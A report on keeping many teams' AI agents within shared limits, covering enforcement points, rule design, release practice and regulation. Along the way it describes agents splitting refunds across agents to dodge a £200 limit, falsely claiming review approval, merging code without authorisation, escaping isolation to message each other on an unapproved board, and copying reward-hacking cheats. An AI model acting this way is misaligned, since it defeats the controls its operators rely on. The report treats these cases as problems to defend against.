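The business agent is allowed to read orders and pay refunds. The web agent can also change addresses, but it couldn't do so on the business agent's behalf. This restriction wouldn't stop the split refund, because both agents are allowed to pay refunds. The web team's check would also have to account for what the customer had already received, so Tallam's design records earlier actions in the session. Tallam has tested only the core of the software, without live agents.

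There seems to be no public account of a company losing money because one team's agent used another team's agent to get round a limit. The nearest evidence from real work comes from the coding sessions that Zhang studied. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. If the web agent accepted another agent's "already approved" as proof, such a false claim would be enough to release a payment.

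Agents may also cooperate in ways nobody planned. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during the July 2026 security tests in which OpenAI's models broke out of isolation. This happened in a test, but it suggests that a record of official handovers may not include everything agents pass to each other.

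A strict guardrail in one team may not protect another team that shares its records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see teammates' submissions, some of which contained cheats meant to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

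These are experimental tasks with a clear incentive to pass, and the rates in ordinary office work could be much lower. But the shop's teams might well share a customer's case history. If the business team's check stopped its agent from splitting a claim, the web team's agent could read about the attempt in the history and copy it, and the web team's check would let it through.

### Measuring disagreement

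To find such differences, the shop can run the same claims through every team's agent and record whether each agent allows, blocks or escalates them. Each agent should run in its own harness with its own guardrails, under the same controlled conditions as a replay set. The shop should take the outcome from the test payment system, since an agent's reply can be wrong about what the agent did. If any part of a claim goes to an employee, the whole claim counts as escalated.

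Pairwise disagreement is the share of cases in which two teams' agents produce different outcomes. Suppose the shop tests the £200 rule with 100 cases: 60 single refunds of £150, 20 single refunds of £450, 10 claims split into three payments, and 10 customers with two unrelated refunds of £150 on one day. The telephone agent escalates four of the ten split claims and handles the other cases the same way as the web agent.

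| Pair of teams | All 100 cases | 10 split claims | 10 customers with unrelated refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and web | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Telephone and business | 16% | 60% | 100% |
| Web and business | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The overall figures are low because 80 of the 100 cases are easy. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The web agent allows 80% of the cases and the business agent allows 60%. If each decided at random at those rates, they would agree 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). They actually agree 80% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

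The shop should report the results separately by rule and by severity. A disagreement on a split claim can cost £300 or more, while one on unrelated refunds only makes a customer wait. Which outcomes differ also matters. If one agent blocks a payment and another escalates it, no money moves without a person's decision, but if one allows it and another escalates it, money does move without that decision, and the report should name the team whose agent paid.

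The telephone agent also needs repeated runs. If it allows a split claim in 60% of runs and the web agent always allows it, the two agents will disagree 40% of the time, but two runs of the telephone agent will disagree 48% of the time. The correction for run-to-run variation that applies to two versions of one agent also applies here, and reduces the 40% to 16%.

### When agreement is wrong

Low disagreement doesn't show that the guardrails work, because they may all make the same mistake. In Hu's example, two models acting as content filters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, so they would have passed a test of disagreement.

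Models can share such habits even when different companies make them. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce misleading arguments. The rates at which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused particular requests had a correlation of 0.68, while the correlation for every other pair was between -0.13 and 0.13. If one team's filter used Claude and another's used GPT, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated systems. Suppose two filters each miss 30% of harmful messages. Both will miss 9% of the messages if their errors are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones.

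The shop therefore needs people to decide the right outcome for each shared case before the agents run it, and should report each team's error rate beside the disagreement figures. Some cases should involve more than one team. For example, a customer could claim £150 from each of the three agents on the same day for parts of one £450 order. If the business team's total includes only its own payments, all three agents will pay. The disagreement figure for this case will be zero, even though the shop has again paid £450 without anyone's approval.

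## What keeps many teams' agents within the same limits?

The most direct way to hold many agents to one limit is to send all their actions through the same check. At the online shop, a shared check would apply the £200 rule to the web, telephone and business teams' agents, replacing the three different ways those teams enforce it now. This can prevent large unapproved payments, but it can't prevent drift below the limit, because an agent that starts to accept weak £180 claims never triggers the check. The shop therefore also has to control how it releases changes and decide in advance how to respond to alarms.

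### A refund at the shared enforcement point

Suppose the business team's agent proposes a refund of £150 for one of three broken coffee grinders. Software between the agent and the payment system holds the request and translates it into a standard form, because each team's harness describes refunds differently. The form in *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has nine fields, including the agent, the session, the type of action and its target.

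The enforcement point then attaches the agent's identity and the history of the claim. Both have to come from records that the agent can't edit, because an agent may falsely say it has approval. OpenAgentFlow relies on what its own checkpoints have observed, and its fixed rules ignore an agent's unsupported account of where data came from.

Next, the software applies the current rules and allows the refund, blocks it or sends it to an employee. It records the decision, the rule and the rule's version.

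Chen and colleagues tested OpenAgentFlow on 1,220 cases from a public benchmark. It stopped 96.59% of the unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 1.96% of the safe ones. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 valid claims a day would wrongly hold up about 20. A refund limit should do better because it only compares numbers, whereas OpenAgentFlow also has to interpret some actions. The researchers could add rules without modifying the agents, which is the main attraction for a company with many teams, but the system covers only actions that pass through it.

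### What an agent is told and what it can do

Some controls in IBM's policy system for its CUGA agent only add text to the model's input, while others, such as the approval step, can stop an action regardless of the model's output.

In IBM's experiment, Shlomov and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on 26 back-office tasks with different numbers of policies. The average success rate rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. According to the paper's appendix, four of the five policies were instructions and the other was a set of warnings about unreliable tools. The experiment is therefore evidence that well-timed instructions help an agent finish its work, but it doesn't measure how well blocking or approval works. The policies also targeted mistakes the agent had made on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

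The extra text also costs money. In IBM's main comparison on these tasks, the policy system raised GPT-4.1's token use from 2.7 million to 8.8 million.

Telling an agent about a limit still helps when software enforces it. An agent that knows the rule will propose fewer refunds that the software has to block, and it can explain the delay to the customer. If the software blocks a refund without explanation, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, such as splitting the payment.

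### Rules that take earlier steps into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy j as a function:

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including details such as its owner and purpose. P is the path of steps the agent has taken so far in this task, s\* is the proposed next action, and Σ is a record shared across the organisation. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can recompute any past decision.

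Ordinary access control is a simple policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A system prompt makes some paths less likely, but it isn't a policy in this sense because it doesn't evaluate or stop proposed actions.

The shop's policy could catch the split refund by adding the proposed amount to any earlier refunds on the same order. It would return 1 if the total exceeded £200 and no employee had approved it, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this policy with simpler guardrails.

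| Guardrail | Inputs it uses | First £150 | Second £150, same agent | Second £150, another team's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to pay refunds | A and the type of s\* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on each payment | s\* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total from the agent's own path | P and s\* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from the shared record | s\* and Σ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the business agent hands the second payment to the web agent, only the shared record stops it. Counting by order also avoids two problems with the business team's daily total, which delays unrelated refunds and misses payments spread over several days.

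The shop still pays out the first £150 before anyone sees that the claim is worth £450. To prevent that, the check would need access to the agent's plan. Tallam considers the point when an agent forms its plan the most valuable time to intervene, but few harnesses let outside software intervene then. The shop could get most of the benefit by making the refund tool require the value of the whole claim as well as the payment amount.

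A shared total can also fail when agents act at the same time. If two agents ask to refund £150 at the same moment, both may find that the shop has paid nothing yet. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, deals with this by counting amounts reserved but not yet paid. Kaptein and two co-authors are all affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine of this kind. They acknowledge that the engine's shared record can lag behind and may miss violations when many agents act at once.

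*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel to the split refund, in which a purchasing agent makes three $90 purchases that each respect a $100 limit but together break a $250 daily limit.

Their paper is conceptual and comes mostly from a vendor, but another of its examples usefully illustrates how a check can fail when it relies on a count that other software has reduced. In it, an insurer requires a senior review of any application with three or more exceptions, and an application arrives with four. One piece of software resolves an address mismatch, another removes a duplicate claim and a third dismisses a small discrepancy, each within its authority. The final check counts one exception and lets the application through without senior review. Kurady and colleagues recommend recomputing such counts from the original evidence. For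 the shop, that means reading the total from the payment system rather than from an agent's summary, which might leave something out.

The agent could also call the second payment a goodwill credit, which a total of refunds would miss. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that gives value to a customer, whichever tool the agent uses. Taken literally, that would require an employee to approve even a £5 credit. Counting refunds and credits in the same total would catch the second payment with less work.

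### When the rules block useful work

A rule can be too coarse, and several reasonable rules can also add up to an unreasonable one. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of all policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a refund a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that blocks everything above 30% would stop this refund, although each policy scored it at only 5%. The formula also treats the policies as independent. If all ten scores were based on the same unusual delivery address, the true probability might still be close to 5%.

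The individual scores are also rough for now. Kaptein and colleagues write that Kyvvu's engine treats them as signs of severity because nobody yet has enough labelled runs to turn them into probabilities. They expect most business rules to return only 0 or 1, which avoids the problem.

They also advise trying out a new rule in a mode that flags violations without blocking anything. If the shop tested its order-total rule this way for two weeks, it could read the flagged refunds and count how many an employee would have approved. This is an easy way to find a badly written rule, though it doesn't show how agents will react once the rule starts to block them.

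Agents can work under strict controls with only a modest drop in the number of tasks they complete. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. In a benchmark, agents completed 77% of tasks with this defence and 84% without it. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on how much harm the blocked actions could have done.

### Competing designs and how far they have been tested

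The designs differ most in what they can do besides allow or block an action. Tallam's five-plane architecture makes each decision in one place and uses the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls to carry it out. The architecture can also pause an action, send it to a person, postpone it, reverse it afterwards, change the request or narrow the agent's permissions.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) adds obligations. Deontic logic is the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. In the system the paper describes, permission to make a payment can carry an obligation to file a report by a deadline, and a separate rule can waive that obligation for certain customers. The software creates the obligation automatically, but the agent still has to fulfil it, so the system tracks the deadline and flags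 it if the agent misses it.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the vendor SuperAgentX AI, concentrates on conflicts between rules. A rule that blocks an action overrides one that requires approval, which overrides one that allows the action. If no rule applies, the software blocks the action.

| Design | What its authors tested | Real company workload? |
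|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Nothing, the paper is conceptual | No |
| Shlomov and colleagues (CUGA) | Agents on 53 benchmark tasks | No |
| Tallam (five-plane) | Core software, with simulated agents and controls | No |
| Joshi and colleagues (deontic) | A prototype with simulated credentials | No |
| Raghav and colleagues (UPA) | Nine decisions, plus speed tests | No |
| Chen and colleagues (OpenAgentFlow) | Benchmark cases and 98 recorded runs on Android | No |

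OpenAgentFlow has the strongest evidence in the table that a shared check can catch unsafe actions from different kinds of agent. The tests of the five-plane core and UPA mostly confirm, as expected, that software applies rules as written. None of the papers measured whether several teams in one company became more consistent after adopting a shared enforcement point.

### Delay and central failure

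Applying the rules takes very little time. In Tallam's test, making a decision with 32 rules took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. Joshi and colleagues report less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing the request to another program on the same computer. Raghav and colleagues measured a median of 3.1 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17.2 milliseconds with 5,000, with the matching rule placed last each time. A real company would have to add the time to reach a remote server.

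Other parts of a check can be much slower. A scanner for personal data took 2.4 seconds on average in tests by Raghav and colleagues, and an employee's approval can take hours. The shop can therefore check every refund against hundreds of rules, but should reserve slow scans and human approval for refunds that need them.

A more serious objection is that a mistake in the shared rule affects every team. If somebody types £2,000 instead of £200, all three teams' agents will pay refunds of £1,900 without approval. With separate guardrails, the same slip would affect only one team. The shop can reduce this risk by treating an edit to the rule like any other change, giving it a version number, running the replay set and trying it with one team first.

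Urgent tightening is an exception. Kaptein and colleagues describe policy changes that reach all agents immediately, which is useful when fraud is under way. Setting a limit too strictly by mistake mostly causes delays, whereas setting it too loosely costs money, so it makes sense to apply stricter rules at once and introduce looser ones in stages. AESP similarly requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions.

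The enforcement point can also fail. If the software then blocks everything, which is the safer choice for payments, no team can pay refunds until the enforcement point recovers. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) and *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) both propose managing the rules centrally and applying them in small programs beside each agent. These programs shorten the delay and could keep working with their latest copy of the rules if the central system fails.

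But a local program can't check what other agents have paid when it can't reach the shared record. During an outage, the shop could limit each of its three agents to £50 per order, so that even if all three paid on the same order, the customer would receive at most £150 without approval.

An attacker who gained control of the central software would control every decision. Tallam proposes keeping a log from which auditors can recompute decisions and spot false ones. This can detect an attack afterwards but not prevent it, and the log needs protection too. In Tallam's test, linking each record to the one before revealed 88.2% of deletions; the rest were at the end of the log. Regularly certifying the latest record raised the figure to 100%.

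### Company limits, team limits and exceptions

Teams face different risks, so a shared enforcement point shouldn't mean one limit for everybody. In the earlier example, an employee's check paid for itself above £60 for telephone refunds, £200 for web refunds and £1,200 for business customers. The shop can make £200 the company-wide limit and let any team set a lower one. The limit that applies is then the smaller of the two:

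limit = min(company limit, team limit)

The telephone team can lower its limit to £60 without asking anyone. If the business team writes a rule that allows refunds up to £1,200, refunds above £200 still need approval under the company's rule. UPA's order of precedence produces this result automatically. AESP instead approves an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it. That suits a person who sets separate budgets for different suppliers, but in a company one team's loose rule would override everyone else's stricter ones.

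The business team therefore needs an exception. Joshi and colleagues let a company specify which permission overrides which prohibition, and who must approve the exception. At the shop, the rule could allow refunds of up to £1,200 to business customers, despite the £200 limit, if the finance director, rather than a manager in the business team, has signed the exception.

Each exception should also have an owner, a recorded reason and an expiry date that the software enforces. If the Christmas refund cap had expired on 31 December, nobody would have needed to remember to lower it. An owner who wants to renew an exception has to look at the losses again, and if nobody renews it, the limit returns to £200. This will sometimes delay business refunds for a day in January, but the delay is worth accepting because it reveals that an exception has no owner.

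A strict default with recorded exceptions is safer for the shop than a company limit of £1,200 that other teams are relied on to lower, provided there are few enough exceptions for somebody to read them all. The £1,200 limit would avoid exceptions, but a new team that forgot to set a lower one would start with £1,200.

Joshi and colleagues argue that recorded limits also counter what they call authority creep, in which teams gradually relax an agent's confirmation rules until a system with dangerous powers has only the oversight designed for a cautious pilot project. If the limit is a rule in the shared system, raising it becomes a decision recorded under someone's name. Their prototype can resolve conflicts between rules, but they leave open how to define a formal procedure that lets a local authority add to its parent's rules without overriding them.

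### Agents outside the enforcement point

A shared check limits only the agents that use it, and companies often have several systems to connect to it. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey which found that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once, and that 21% of enterprises can't stop runaway agent spending in real time.

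A register of agents helps find the gaps. Kaptein and colleagues propose that no agent should run until somebody has registered its purpose, owner, risk class, tools and a hash of its definition. The enforcement point recomputes the hash at the start of each task and rejects the agent if the hash has changed. This would stop an agent whose system prompt a manager had edited without approval. It wouldn't reveal that a supplier had redirected a model alias, because the alias in the definition would stay the same.

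The register should also record whether each agent's actions pass through the enforcement point. The shop can check this against its payment records. If the payment system shows 1,000 refunds in a week and the enforcement point approved 940, the other 60 bypassed it. Employees may have made some of them by hand, and the rest probably came from agents that the shop needs to find. A stronger measure is to give only the enforcement point the password to the payment system, so that agents that bypass it can't make payments.

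Agents bought from a supplier are harder to keep within the same limits. Some suppliers provide records of an agent's actions but no way to block an action in advance, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that a company can then only detect violations afterwards. If the bought agent pays refunds through the shop's own payment system, the shop can still put the check there. If the supplier makes the payments, the shop has to rely on the product's own refund limit, compare the records with its rules every day, and decide whether it can accept a day's worth of mistakes.

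### Releasing a change

For each release, the shop pins the version of every part that its traces record, from the model to the help pages, and gives the set one version number. Changing only one part at a time makes the cause of a problem easier to find.

The shop then runs the replay set on the old and new releases. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment, ties that decision to the model, the harness and a stated oversight policy. An agent might be fit to handle refunds only if employees approve the large ones.

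The framework also separates policies by whether they can interrupt the agent, which affects how much testing is necessary. If policies only decide where the agent's finished work goes, the shop can try several on the same set of recorded runs. If they can interrupt the agent, the shop has to run the agent again under each policy, because an interruption may change what the agent does next. For example, recorded runs with a £300 limit can't show whether the agent would start splitting claims if the limit dropped to £200.

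If the replay results are good, the shop sends a small share of real customers, perhaps 5%, to the new release. It should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same release so that nobody gets two different answers about one claim. Because both releases then handle a similar mix of cases in the same week, any difference in their results is probably due to the agent rather than the customers.

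A small trial can detect only large problems. At 1,000 claims a day, the new release would handle 150 in three days. If none led to an unapproved large payment, the shop could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2%, because a 2% rate would have only a 5% chance of producing none (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial could easily miss a 1% rate, which would mean ten such payments a day after a full release.

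That is one reason to expand in steps, say from 5% to 25% and then to everyone. The shop also has to wait long enough at each step for mistakes to surface. If customers usually take two weeks to complain about a refused claim, having no complaints in the first three days is weak evidence that the agent handles refusals correctly.

Rolling back means returning to the previous numbered release. This works only if the old model is still available, so the shop should finish testing well before the supplier retires it. The shop should also restore the agent's memory from before the newer release. A rollback can't recover refunds the agent has already paid, so Tallam would require approval before any irreversible action, however well the agent has performed.

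Companies disagree about whether a person should approve each step. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on whether organisations let agents put certain code or system changes into use based on automated tests alone. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they allow this or are preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point fall in one month may be due as much to a different group of respondents as to changed opinions, and the figure combines current practice with plans. For refunds, automated tests could reasonably stop a release on their own, and a person could decide whether to expand it.

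### What an alarm should trigger

Each alarm needs a first response that employees can carry out before they know the cause. The shop's list might look like this.

| Alarm | First response | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid £450 without approval | Send all its refunds to employees | Finance director |
| A new release refunds more disputed claims in the replay set | Return to the previous release | The agent's owner |
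| The live refund rate rises but the replay results don't | Compare the mix of claims and the agent's current memory | The agent's owner |
| A monitor detects a change in the supplier's model | Run the replay set | The agent's owner |

Switching an agent off can cause trouble, because employees have to take over its work. A milder response is to lower its limit to £50 while somebody investigates. The agent can still settle small claims, and employees see any above £50.

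An investigation may show that the agent has changed for the better, or that the company can accept the change. The company then needs a new baseline, or the same alarm will keep going off. Approving a new baseline also approves the change in behaviour, so the approver should be someone with the authority to order that change. If the agent now refunds more disputed claims, that person is the finance director, who is responsible for the losses. The team that runs the agent can recommend a new baseline but shouldn't approve it alone, since it has an interest in stopping the alarm.

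The approver should read some of the cases that now end differently and record the reason for the decision. The shop should also keep its old baselines. Suppose the agent refunds 30% of disputed claims, and four releases in a row each raise the rate by three points. Each increase may be small enough to pass when compared with the previous release, but a comparison with last year's baseline would show that the rate has risen to 42%.

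For the same reason, software shouldn't replace the baseline automatically after an alarm. Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor does replace it, which makes sense for a supplier's endpoint because the next question is whether the model changes again. Doing the same for an agent's conduct would make every unapproved change the new standard.

### Do mature controls reduce rollbacks?

The best-known figures on how often companies withdraw agents come from *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a report by Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses. Sinch surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in 10 countries and six industries. Of the organisations that had deployed AI agents for customer communications, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The figure was 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature.

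It would be easy to conclude that guardrails don't work. Sinch suggests instead that organisations with better monitoring notice failures that others miss. Both explanations fit the numbers. An organisation reports a rollback only if an agent fails and somebody notices and acts:

share reporting a rollback = share with a failure × share of those that notice and act

Suppose that 90% of organisations have had a failure, whatever their maturity, and that 82% of those affected noticed and acted, compared with 90% among the most mature. Then 74% of organisations overall, and 81% of the most mature, would have noticed a failure and acted on it. The percentages would be the same if failures had occurred in 82% of organisations overall and 90% of the most mature, and 90% of those affected in both groups had noticed and acted. Sinch would need to know about the failures that nobody noticed to choose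 between these explanations.

Another possible explanation is that some organisations have more agents, or have run them for longer. The question in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) was whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down because of a governance failure, so these organisations have had more chances to answer yes. If each agent has a 20% chance of a rollback, an organisation with six agents has a 74% chance of at least one, and one with eight has an 83% chance. Sinch also found that financial firms with mature guardrails tended to be further along with deployment.

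The order of events is also unknown. Some organisations may have built mature guardrails because an agent had failed. Others may have made rollbacks easy, and so use them for faults that another company would leave in place. In both cases, a high rollback rate would be compatible with good controls. The respondents judged the maturity of their own guardrails, so the 81% may include some organisations with poor ones.

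One result slightly supports the idea that visibility matters. Technical leaders were more likely than business leaders to report rollbacks (77% versus 69%). People closer to the systems may know of more failures, but they may also count smaller events as rollbacks.

Sinch's chart of causes lists leaks of customer data (30.7%), false statements or risk to the brand (20.8%), an inability to audit the agent (16.8%) and other governance reasons (5.9%). These percentages, and those for "no" and "don't know", all match a group of exactly 101 people. For example, 31 out of 101 is 30.7%. The chart may therefore describe a small subgroup, especially since Sinch gives slightly different figures elsewhere.

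Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, has interpreted the 81% both as a sign of good control and as evidence that control isn't working, which are hard to reconcile. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* quotes him as saying that higher rollback rates "reflect better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less, they're seeing failures sooner* repeats his argument. But in Sinch's own article, Morris says that "if governance was the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less".

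Sinch concludes from that second reading that companies should look to their communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also reports that confident organisations had no fewer failures, so the correlation is a poor reason to expect better infrastructure to prevent failures.

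## Who is required to monitor deployed agents?

Few companies have a specific legal duty to check their agents for drift. The European Union's AI Act will require monitoring of agents used for certain sensitive decisions, but not before December 2027. Banks and brokers have older duties to supervise their business, and these cover agents too. Most other official documents on agents are only advice, but a company that ignores them is still responsible for what its agent does.

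### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system's classification depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems are either AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as lifts, or stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services.

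| Agent | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Pays refunds for an online shop | No |
| Writes ordinary business software | No |
| Screens job applicants | Yes |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Decides claims about disputed card payments | Probably not |

An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that only checks whether a loan application is complete might be exempt on this basis, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

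In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for Annex III systems had been due to begin in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

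Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a loan agent in 2026 could therefore run it well into 2028 without these duties.

The EU's delay doesn't cover the transparency duty for systems that deal directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The supplier of the shop's refund agent must therefore design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI. But this duty doesn't require anyone to check whether the agent still applies the refund rules.

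### What suppliers and deployers will have to do

The Act divides the work of monitoring between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that buys a finished loan agent is only a deployer, and its supplier is the provider. A bank that builds its own loan agent on a rented model is both, and the company that rents out the model supplies one component.

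| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs relevant events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep the logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use |

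Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, including detecting risks and substantial modifications. For most systems it doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain, so a log that omits the model's version might comply and still be useless for finding the cause of drift. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for a company that wants to compare an agent's behaviour with a year earlier.

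Article 14 requires human oversight that lets people detect anomalies and unexpected performance and helps them stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. An interface that shows one decision at a time might address overtrust with a warning, but it would hardly help anyone notice a slow rise in approvals.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention approval rates, a deployer could follow them and still miss a change in those rates. Banks meet this monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs with the records that law already requires.

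A deployer must also tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system, if it has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Once the provider knows of the incident, it normally has at most 15 days to notify the authorities. The provider must also correct a system that no longer complies with the Act.

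A provider monitoring its system under Article 72 has a broader view than a deployer because it can compare many customers, but much of the data it needs is in the deployers' systems. A provider that sees its agent recommend a loan may never learn whether an employee overruled the recommendation or whether the borrower repaid.

### When a change is a substantial modification

A provider has to assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before releasing it, and again after a substantial modification. For hiring and loan agents, providers generally carry out this assessment themselves. A change after release counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

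Replacing the model in a loan agent could meet this test if the new model is less accurate than the requirements allow, but not if the provider planned and assessed the replacement from the start. According to the Act's preamble, essentially the same test determines whether a "significant change" has ended the exemption for an older system.

Gradual drift fits the test poorly because the test is about changes to the system, whereas drift is a change in behaviour that may have many small causes. Suppose a provider declared that its loan agent was right in 94% of test cases, and six updates then each lowered that figure by half a percentage point. No single update looks important, but the agent is now right in only 91% of cases. The definition refers back to the original assessment, so the total loss ought to count, provided somebody has kept the original baseline.

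Drift through saved memories is even harder to classify, because nobody edits the agent and a new note about a customer may not count as a change to the system. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance. It also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This requirement is more relevant to agents' memories, but an agent can store notes without any change to its model, and it is unclear from the Act whether that counts as learning.

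A deployer can also take over the provider's duties for an agent by changing the agent or its use. This happens if a bank substantially modifies a high-risk agent, or starts using an ordinary customer-service agent to assess borrowers. A manager could cause this by writing a few lines in a system prompt.

### Banks and brokers in the United States

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other banking regulators in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. Footnote 3 says this is because these models are new and changing quickly. It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) bulletin announcing the guidance, states the exclusion in its main text.

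The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. It therefore covers neither the bank's agent nor a simple coded limit on the agent's payments, but it still covers any conventional credit-scoring model the agent consults.

The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe. Joshi and colleagues cite the footnote as evidence that regulators have declined to supply the oversight agents need. That fairly describes this document, but regulators still have their powers over banks that use agents. According to the OCC bulletin, the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

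A bank could still use the guidance's advice on purchased models, which is to keep comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes even when the vendor won't share the code and data.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, discusses agents in its guide for 2026, the *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, track its actions and decisions, restrict its behaviour, and decide where a person should be involved. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when. In the section on outside vendors, it describes firms that keep an inventory of vendors' software, including version numbers, and adjust default settings to suit their needs.

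FINRA presents these as points to consider and practices it has seen, and says the report creates no new requirements. But its existing rules are binding whatever technology a firm uses, and one of them requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. A brokerage firm that let an agent handle customers' accounts without tracking what the agent did could break that rule, even though the rule isn't specific to AI.

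### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's guidance deals with drift most directly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May with feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

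IMDA recommends continuing to test agents after launch, in case model drift or a changed environment affects them. It also lists events that should trigger a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, a change in the business or unusual behaviour by the agent. The unusual behaviour trigger suits gradual drift better than the EU's test, because a company can start a review without first identifying a change.

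IMDA suggests a full review for model updates and a lighter one for minor changes such as prompt refinements. Reviewing prompt changes lightly is risky, as Anthropic found when it added length limits to Claude Code's prompt. A company would do better to choose the level of review based on a prompt edit's results on the replay set than on how small the edit looks.

The framework also warns that different users tend to define prompt-based safeguards differently, and it recommends fixed system-level rules over prompts for riskier actions. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC in Singapore divides responsibility for a report-writing agent. A business owner answers for the agent's use, a risk team advises on controls, and users check each draft. The team that built the agent watches for model changes so that users don't have to.

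*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) considers who can act when agents interact. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it with funding from Australia's industry department. The paper makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can impose any controls it likes. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, which can settle liability and require members to report incidents to each other. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The second can also apply to teams inside one company, because an "organisation" here can be any unit that governs its own agents. The shop's web and business teams would then need an agreement on refunds, as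 two companies would.

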